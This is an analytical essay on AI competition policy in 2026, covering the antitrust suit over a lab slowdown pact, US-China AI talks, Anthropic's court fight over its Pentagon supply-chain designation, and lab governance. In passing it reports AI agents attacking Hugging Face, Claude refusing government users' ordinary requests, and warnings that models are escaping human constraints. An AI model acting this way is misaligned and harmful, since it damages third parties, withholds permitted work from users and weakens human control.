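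Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. On September 18 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They sought an injunction and triple damages, arguing that a slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable.

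*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

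The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and praise for a rival's essay may not be enough to show one. But even a weak case can lead a company's lawyers to advise against detailed talks with rivals. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already warned that fear of antitrust law could deter useful cooperation such as joint safety testing.

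Others doubt that the companies need special treatment. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Earlier that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a public inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors.

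Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when a model passes a defined danger threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would be the game's penalty, and it shows that competition constrains Congress less than it constrains the companies. Competition among American labs limits what each can do, but Congress can regulate all of them at once, so only the race with China limits Congress in the same way.

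### The statement against Anthropic

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He asked instead for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The institute, by contrast, conditionally offered to pause, but both positions depend on rules that also bind competitors.

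On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organized a well-known 2023 warning about extinction from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited Anthropic's dropped commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

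Amodei defended the company's record in his essay the same month, writing that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its approach left less total risk from AI than there would be without the company. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The signers and Amodei disagree about how much choice a company has. The signers' criticism makes most sense if Anthropic could have kept its promise and made a difference by doing so. Anthropic's defense is that rivals would have taken its place. Both could be partly right, because a leading lab that stops no longer adds to the race, even if others continue. How much this would slow the others depends on how much they copy the leader, which the two-company game doesn't include.

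Staff at several labs have also said that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Their statement, reported by The AI Daily Brief, has over 1,100 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI development. They know the pressure firsthand, but the claim also excuses their own part in the competition.

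### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help build trust, since each government would learn about some of the other's accidents, but it does not require either country to slow its AI development.

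Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

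Without a written text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking its word. Earlier international agreements were in writing but required very little. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed in 2023, is to meet again.

A stronger promise would also be hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, but two of the problems it identifies would also affect a promise to slow down. AI might make a country so powerful that today's penalties would no longer restrain it, and a new leader might not keep an old promise. The paper adds that a foreign government may not distinguish between American companies and the American state. Chinese military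 researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American national power. A private promise by Anthropic to slow down might therefore not reassure Beijing, which could suspect that the US government was continuing the work elsewhere.

Chinese officials may be growing more worried about the technology itself. In November an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

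Such beliefs could change the game even without a penalty. If a government thinks that racing alone could end in losing control of AI, it might value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. Its best choice would then be to slow if it trusted the other country to slow too, but it would still race if it expected the other to race. Shared fear therefore makes an agreement easier to reach, but the countries would still need one. One essay is limited evidence of what Xi and other top leaders believe. Chinese diplomats have reasons to sound cautious abroad, and the government still has ambitious targets for spreading AI through the economy.

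### Does racing bring security?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks governments have misjudged what they would gain by racing. He calls their policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that they give up safety rules now in order to win the race, and plan to deal with the risks later. If every country does this, all become less safe, a result he calls mutually assured deregulation. The policy makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

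1. A country can turn a burst of speed into a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Arriving first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri's best evidence concerns the first assumption. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Ideas spread through published research, open models and people who change jobs, and reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper each year. The lead still looked short in December 2026, when Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

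Abiri disputes the second assumption by arguing that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, as environmental standards did when they encouraged electric cars. The comparison works for testing standards and liability rules, but not for a rule meant to make developers wait. He disputes the third by arguing that fast, careless development gives adversaries better tools for cyberattacks and disinformation within months, could later help small groups make biological weapons, and may eventually produce systems nobody can control.

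A short lead is not clearly a reason to slow down. If a rival is only three months behind, a six-month delay could put it ahead, which is what officials fear. Abiri concedes that racing might be rational if even a year's advantage were decisive, for example by letting a country secure its critical infrastructure. People who expect AI to improve itself think a few months could be enough, since a small lead might quickly grow into a large one.

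But followers often move fast because they copy. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers, and a follower that relies on this will slow down when the leader does. A leading country that slowed alone would then lose less than the table shows. If its payoff were 1 instead of 0, racing would still be the better choice, but a penalty for racing just above 1 would now be enough to make slowing better in every case.

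### The race as an argument against rules

Skeptics say that companies talk about a race with China mainly to avoid regulation. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google cited the competition in arguing that federal law should preempt those state laws. Even Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. Abiri traces the argument back to 2018, when Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Companies were already using the argument to defend a social network years before ChatGPT, so they probably make it partly because it is convenient.

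Defenders of the competition view reply that the claim can be true even if it is convenient for the companies. The companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the race, partly under pressure from investors, and they probably wouldn't do so just to support a lobbying message. Some have also asked for rules. After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

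Companies' responses to rules that bind all of them help show whether competition or a dislike of regulation drives their behavior. A lab that races only because its rivals do should welcome a law that slows everyone. The record is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although it would have covered every large developer operating in the state. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", a position that the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes as wavering. Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill later disappointed safety advocates.

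Companies can still object that none of these laws would bind Chinese labs. That is a serious objection to a long mandatory pause, but a poor one to publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, because either would take a lab very little time.

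## What the two constitutional systems allow a government to do

American companies can seek help from judges, Congress or the states against federal officials, while Chinese companies have no institution independent of the Party to turn to. This difference matters for power over AI only if it changes what officials and companies do, and the best test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

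### The limits on an American president

The US Constitution divides federal power among Congress, the president and the courts, so a president needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution for anything he does to an AI company. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He did not rely on a statute, arguing instead that his powers as president and commander in chief were enough. Less than eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him, 6 to 3, and he returned the mills.

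Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and later courts have relied heavily on his separate opinion. He distinguished three situations:

1. Congress has authorized what the president did. His power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, and the outcome is uncertain.
3. The president has acted against the will of Congress. His power is then at its weakest.

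Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had set out other ways of handling labor disputes. A president who took over OpenAI's data centers without citing a statute would have a similar problem. But Congress has passed broad laws on defense production, exports and government purchasing, so officials can usually cite one. Most legal disputes are therefore about how far the statute reaches, as with the export-control directive against Anthropic.

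The Supreme Court decided a dispute of this kind in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a case brought by a maker of educational toys. Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" importation in an emergency. The court held, again 6 to 3, that the power to regulate importation did not include the power to impose tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $100 billion from the tariffs over about a year. Trump announced replacement tariffs under a different law on the day of the ruling.

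Other parts of the Constitution protect companies more directly. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions, though courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech. The Fifth Amendment requires due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a legal right, and fair payment if the government takes property for public use. Federalism, the division of power between the federal government and the states, protects companies less reliably, because a state can sue companies the president favors as well as protect those he dislikes.

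### The two uses Anthropic excluded

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can choose and attack a target without human involvement. This history comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the company's two lawsuits.

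In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts.

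Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

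The two sides stated similar aims. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed about who would decide what was allowed. Officials can change their view of what the law permits, but a restriction in a contract would still bind them.

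At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Anthropic received the formal paperwork on March 4. That same day, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

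Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Companies challenge a designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 in a federal trial court. Challenges to a designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The first statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the second covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate it. The government usually applies the label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

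### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the two February 27 orders and the first designation on March 26, and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

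The main evidence of motive was the government's own explanation, a four-page memo by Michael dated March 2, after both public orders had been issued. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that officials had not treated the restrictions as a security risk in the two years they had been in place, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating after announcing the punishment. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

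Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. But it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

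Anthropic won on several other grounds. It had received no notice or chance to respond before the ban. Hegseth had skipped steps that section 3252 requires, and the statute gave him no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But Lin rejected the claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. Anthropic therefore won more on its rights and the wording of statutes than on the principle in *Youngstown*.

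Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) replied in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an essential supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses, and that the ruling gave this too little weight. This uncertainty is a good reason to use another supplier, but it does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude.

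### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic fared worse in the other case, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation while it considered the challenge. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, according to the ruling as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

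On September 25 the same two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. Katsas gave three main reasons in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026):

- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that it would work as needed.
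- The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation, so it did not violate the First Amendment.
- The Pentagon notified the company promptly and then gave it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion, which satisfied due process.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She and the majority disagreed about whether Anthropic fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In May, she had told the lawyers, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If the definition requires something like sabotage, a supplier that openly states its restrictions does not fit it, but almost every software company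 could fit it if "manipulate" includes any control over what a product will do.

*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading and argues that Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. This argument seems right for a statute about supply chain security, though the words "any person" help the government.

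The different statutes explain part of the conflict between the two rulings, but the judges also interpreted the same incidents differently. In one incident, Claude refused a request from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic fixed the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Lin considered these incidents minor misunderstandings, while Katsas thought they gave officials reasonable grounds for doubt.

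Katsas and Rao argue persuasively that a military commander needs to know that a model will do its job, and that training a model to refuse some tasks makes this harder to know. But the statute allows an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Pentagon could have ended its contract, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier. Contractors might still have brought Claude into military systems inside their own products, but the government could have limited Claude's use in those products without calling the company a security risk.

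On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision on the petition by late November.

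### What Anthropic lost and kept

| Measure | Effect | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked since March 26, then ruled unlawful |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Military contractors must end all business with Anthropic | Blocked since March 26, then ruled unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Blocked since March 26, then ruled unlawful |
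| Designation under section 4713 | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | In force, and upheld on September 25 |

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and its place in other companies' military contracts. It had estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the ban, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration.

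The March injunction prevented much of the expected damage. After the D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic a stay in April, military contractors could still buy from the company as long as they kept Claude out of the covered military work, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026). Even the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos that month, as did NASA.

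Some losses went beyond what the law required, because the designation also affects companies it does not legally bind. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* (2026) advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon may find that simpler than proving that Claude was never used on a military project.

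Anthropic also kept its two restrictions, so the Pentagon punished the company without getting the contract term it had demanded. The Pentagon got similar terms from other companies, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic. A court victory would not win back the Pentagon's business, because the Pentagon can lawfully buy elsewhere. The June directive that requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict government use is another reason to expect that the Pentagon would not return.

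### Congress, the FTC and California

Congress could give a president the authority that Truman lacked. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they joined a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It would also require the Energy Department to propose ways to oversee superintelligence, including nationalization. If Congress later authorized a takeover, the president would be in the strongest of Jackson's three positions, though the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay the owners.

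Another bill, the AI LEAD Act by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers under product liability rules. The AI Kill Switch Act and the draft that Anthropic circulated would give the government more explicit power over dangerous systems. Congress had enacted none of these by early December, and bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

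The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models. If the FTC required such changes, it would be using some power to direct the labs, which federal officials have rarely done so far.

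California sued OpenAI on November 16, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was foreseeable because the company's safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI had signed the White House accord less than two months earlier, but the president cannot order a state to drop its lawsuit. The suit is an early test of whether a state can punish a lab for failures that the accord leaves the lab to correct itself. A court would first have to decide what safeguards the law required, which could take years.

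### The Party in Chinese law

China's constitution also contains limits on power. Article 5 requires all political parties to obey the constitution and the law. But a 2018 amendment to Article 1 made the Party's leadership the "defining feature" of Chinese socialism, and no independent body can enforce Article 5 against the Party. The Party controls the Standing Committee of the national legislature, which interprets the constitution and supervises how officials apply it.

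Chinese courts cannot strike down laws. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court seemed to move toward a larger role when it allowed a lower court to rely on the constitutional right to education in the case of a woman whose classmate had stolen her identity to attend school. The court withdrew that interpretation in 2008. A company can ask the Standing Committee to review a regulation that conflicts with a higher law, and the committee sometimes gets ministries or local governments to change their rules. It does this through private discussions among officials, so the company gets no hearing.

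Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law. The text is vaguer than foreign governments often suggest when they cite it as proof that Chinese companies must hand over any data officials want, and Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights. The larger problem for a company is that no independent judge can decide what Article 7 permits. American companies also receive secret demands for data, but they can challenge them in a special court, as Yahoo did in 2007. Yahoo lost the following year, after the government had threatened fines of $250,000 a day.

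Article 18 of China's Company Law provides for Communist Party organizations in every company, including private labs, but Article 170 gives them a leading role only in companies the state funds. Neither article prevents a regulator from influencing a private lab by other means.

China's law promoting the private economy, in force since May 2025, promises private businesses equal treatment and market access, and restricts arbitrary fines and seizures of property. It is partly aimed at local police who cross provincial borders to seize the assets of profitable companies. It also encourages capable private companies to lead major national research projects. But Article 5 requires private businesses to support the Party's leadership. The law may give an AI lab useful protection against a city government that is short of money, but much less against the central government.

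China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, and officials have mostly relied on narrower rules such as the CAC's registration requirements. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a short article on AI. In November 2026 the state planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A statute with clear duties, deadlines and penalties would help labs predict what officials will do, but it would not give them an independent court.

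### Suing the government in China

Companies can sue Chinese agencies over particular decisions, and they sometimes win. Shenzhen Sware Technology, a software company, sued Guangdong's education department for requiring a competitor's product in a student contest. A court ruled in 2015 that the department had abused its power, and a higher court later upheld the ruling. The case shows that judges can rule against a provincial agency when the stakes are low and the agency has favored one business over another.

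Qvod, the maker of a popular video player, was less successful. In 2014 Shenzhen's market regulator fined it 260 million yuan (about $42 million) for copyright violations. Qvod sued, and Guangdong's high court rejected its case in 2018. By then the business had collapsed, and its founder had served a prison sentence in a separate case about pornography. Qvod may well have deserved to lose on copyright, so the outcome alone is not evidence of political interference. But the case shows that a slow lawsuit can do little to help a company that regulators are already dismantling.

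No Chinese AI lab is widely known to have sued the CAC or a central ministry. Under the Foreign Investment Law, the outcome of a national security review is final, so a company in Manus's position may be unable to challenge it in court. A lab that disagrees with an official usually does better to comment on a draft rule or find an ally in another ministry before the government announces a decision. If a lab publicly accused the government of retaliation, as Anthropic did in the United States, a dispute about one product could become a dispute about the founder's loyalty.

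Chinese companies can challenge American security labels by suing the Pentagon, before judges who are more independent than those in China. In 2021, the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded an American judge to block its designation as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon soon removed it from the list. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the D.C. Circuit found in August 2026 that a similar label had deprived Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, of an interest that due process protects.

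### What delay costs

Both governments can act against a company before a court considers the matter, but they differ more in what can happen afterward. In the United States, a judge blocked a president's order within 27 days, and Anthropic kept criticizing the administration while selling to much of the market the administration had tried to close. Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, retired military officers, trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. No Chinese lab has received comparable public support against the Party, and few people in China could safely offer it.

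But a ruling may come too late to matter. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days from early March to remove Claude, and that period ended more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even if Anthropic had won in September, it would have had to try to replace competitors already in place. The Commerce Department lifted the June export controls before any court had ruled on them. American courts can set aside an unlawful agency decision, but they generally cannot make the government pay for the sales a company lost in the meantime.

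The cost of waiting for a court ruling weakens a legal right. Suppose that accepting a government's demand would cost a company $10 million, and that the punishment for refusing would cost it $2 million a month until a court ruled in its favor. If the ruling takes six months, refusing costs $12 million, so the company would lose less money by accepting the demand even if it were certain to win. If a judge suspends the punishment after one month, refusing costs $2 million and the company would do better to fight. The speed of temporary relief can therefore matter more than the final judgment.

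Delay hurts some companies much more than others. Anthropic could afford to wait because most of its revenue came from customers other than the Pentagon, and its managers cared enough about the two restrictions to accept the losses. A start-up with the same legal arguments but the Pentagon as its only large customer would probably have signed by 5 p.m. on February 27.

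## What shareholders want and what states want

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because none of its owners forced its managers to accept them. But owners and officials often want the same thing. If both want a model released on the same day, it makes little difference which of them decides. Control over a lab matters when their aims differ, and where they differ depends on what the law requires of directors, who can replace those directors, and what each government hopes to get from AI.

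### Directors' duties

In practice, Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, does not require directors to maximize profits, though people often say they must. Directors have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. If they meet both, judges apply the "business judgment rule" and do not ask whether the decision was wise.

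An Illinois case, *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), shows how much freedom the law leaves directors. A shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the club refused to install lights, although every other major league team played at night. The club's president reportedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would hurt the neighborhood. The court dismissed the suit, partly because a worse neighborhood might eventually hurt the club too. A lab's directors could defend a delayed release the same way, since a model that helped attackers shut down a hospital would bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

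Directors have less freedom if they openly put another goal above their shareholders' interests. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defense that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist had adopted to protect the website's public-spirited culture, because they had not shown that the defense served shareholders' interests. Directors who sell control of a company for cash must also seek the best price. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), says Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum.

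A public benefit corporation avoids this problem because its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

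Public benefit corporation status lets directors sacrifice profit but puts little pressure on them to do so. Delaware law protects any informed and disinterested decision about how to balance profit against the public benefit, as long as a person of sound judgment could approve it. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they need at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company can also give up the status, as Musk's xAI had done by May 2024.

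Anthropic largely decides how to measure its own success. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress toward five goals, ranging from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. These goals are so broad that a faster release and a slower one could both count as progress.

### Who controls the American labs

| Company | Who controls it | Legal duty beyond profit |
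|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes and 13% of the shares | None |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half of the votes | None |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the company's directors | Public benefit corporation, with stricter rules on safety |
| Anthropic | A trust that elects most directors, and the founders, who hold 50.1% of other votes | Public benefit corporation |

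At Meta and Alphabet, the founders own special shares with ten votes each, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had lost well over half their value, the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged Mark Zuckerberg to cut spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. He laid off 11,000 people soon afterward, but the virtual reality division went on losing more than $10 billion a year. A founder with this much control could also slow down AI development for safety reasons, or speed it up against shareholders' advice.

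OpenAI began as a nonprofit and reorganized in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop the change. They let it proceed on several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including stopping the release of a model.
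- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These conditions require more than ordinary public benefit law does, and state officials obtained them without a new AI statute. But when the reorganization took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the board was largely supervising itself.

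Formal control can fail, as it did at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Those investors had no vote on the board, but they and the staff had structural power, because OpenAI was worth little without its researchers and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

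### Anthropic's trust and its founders

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public. Public investors get Class A shares with one vote each. Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds Class T shares that let it elect a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Employees get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few questions.

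The founders' share was new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it also strengthens them against the trust, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

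The trust also lacked a majority on the board shortly before the listing. In early October, the trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), they must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, that stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees can enforce the agreement themselves, so the arrangement depends mainly on their willingness to challenge founders who know far more about the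 models than they do.

### What a stock market listing changes

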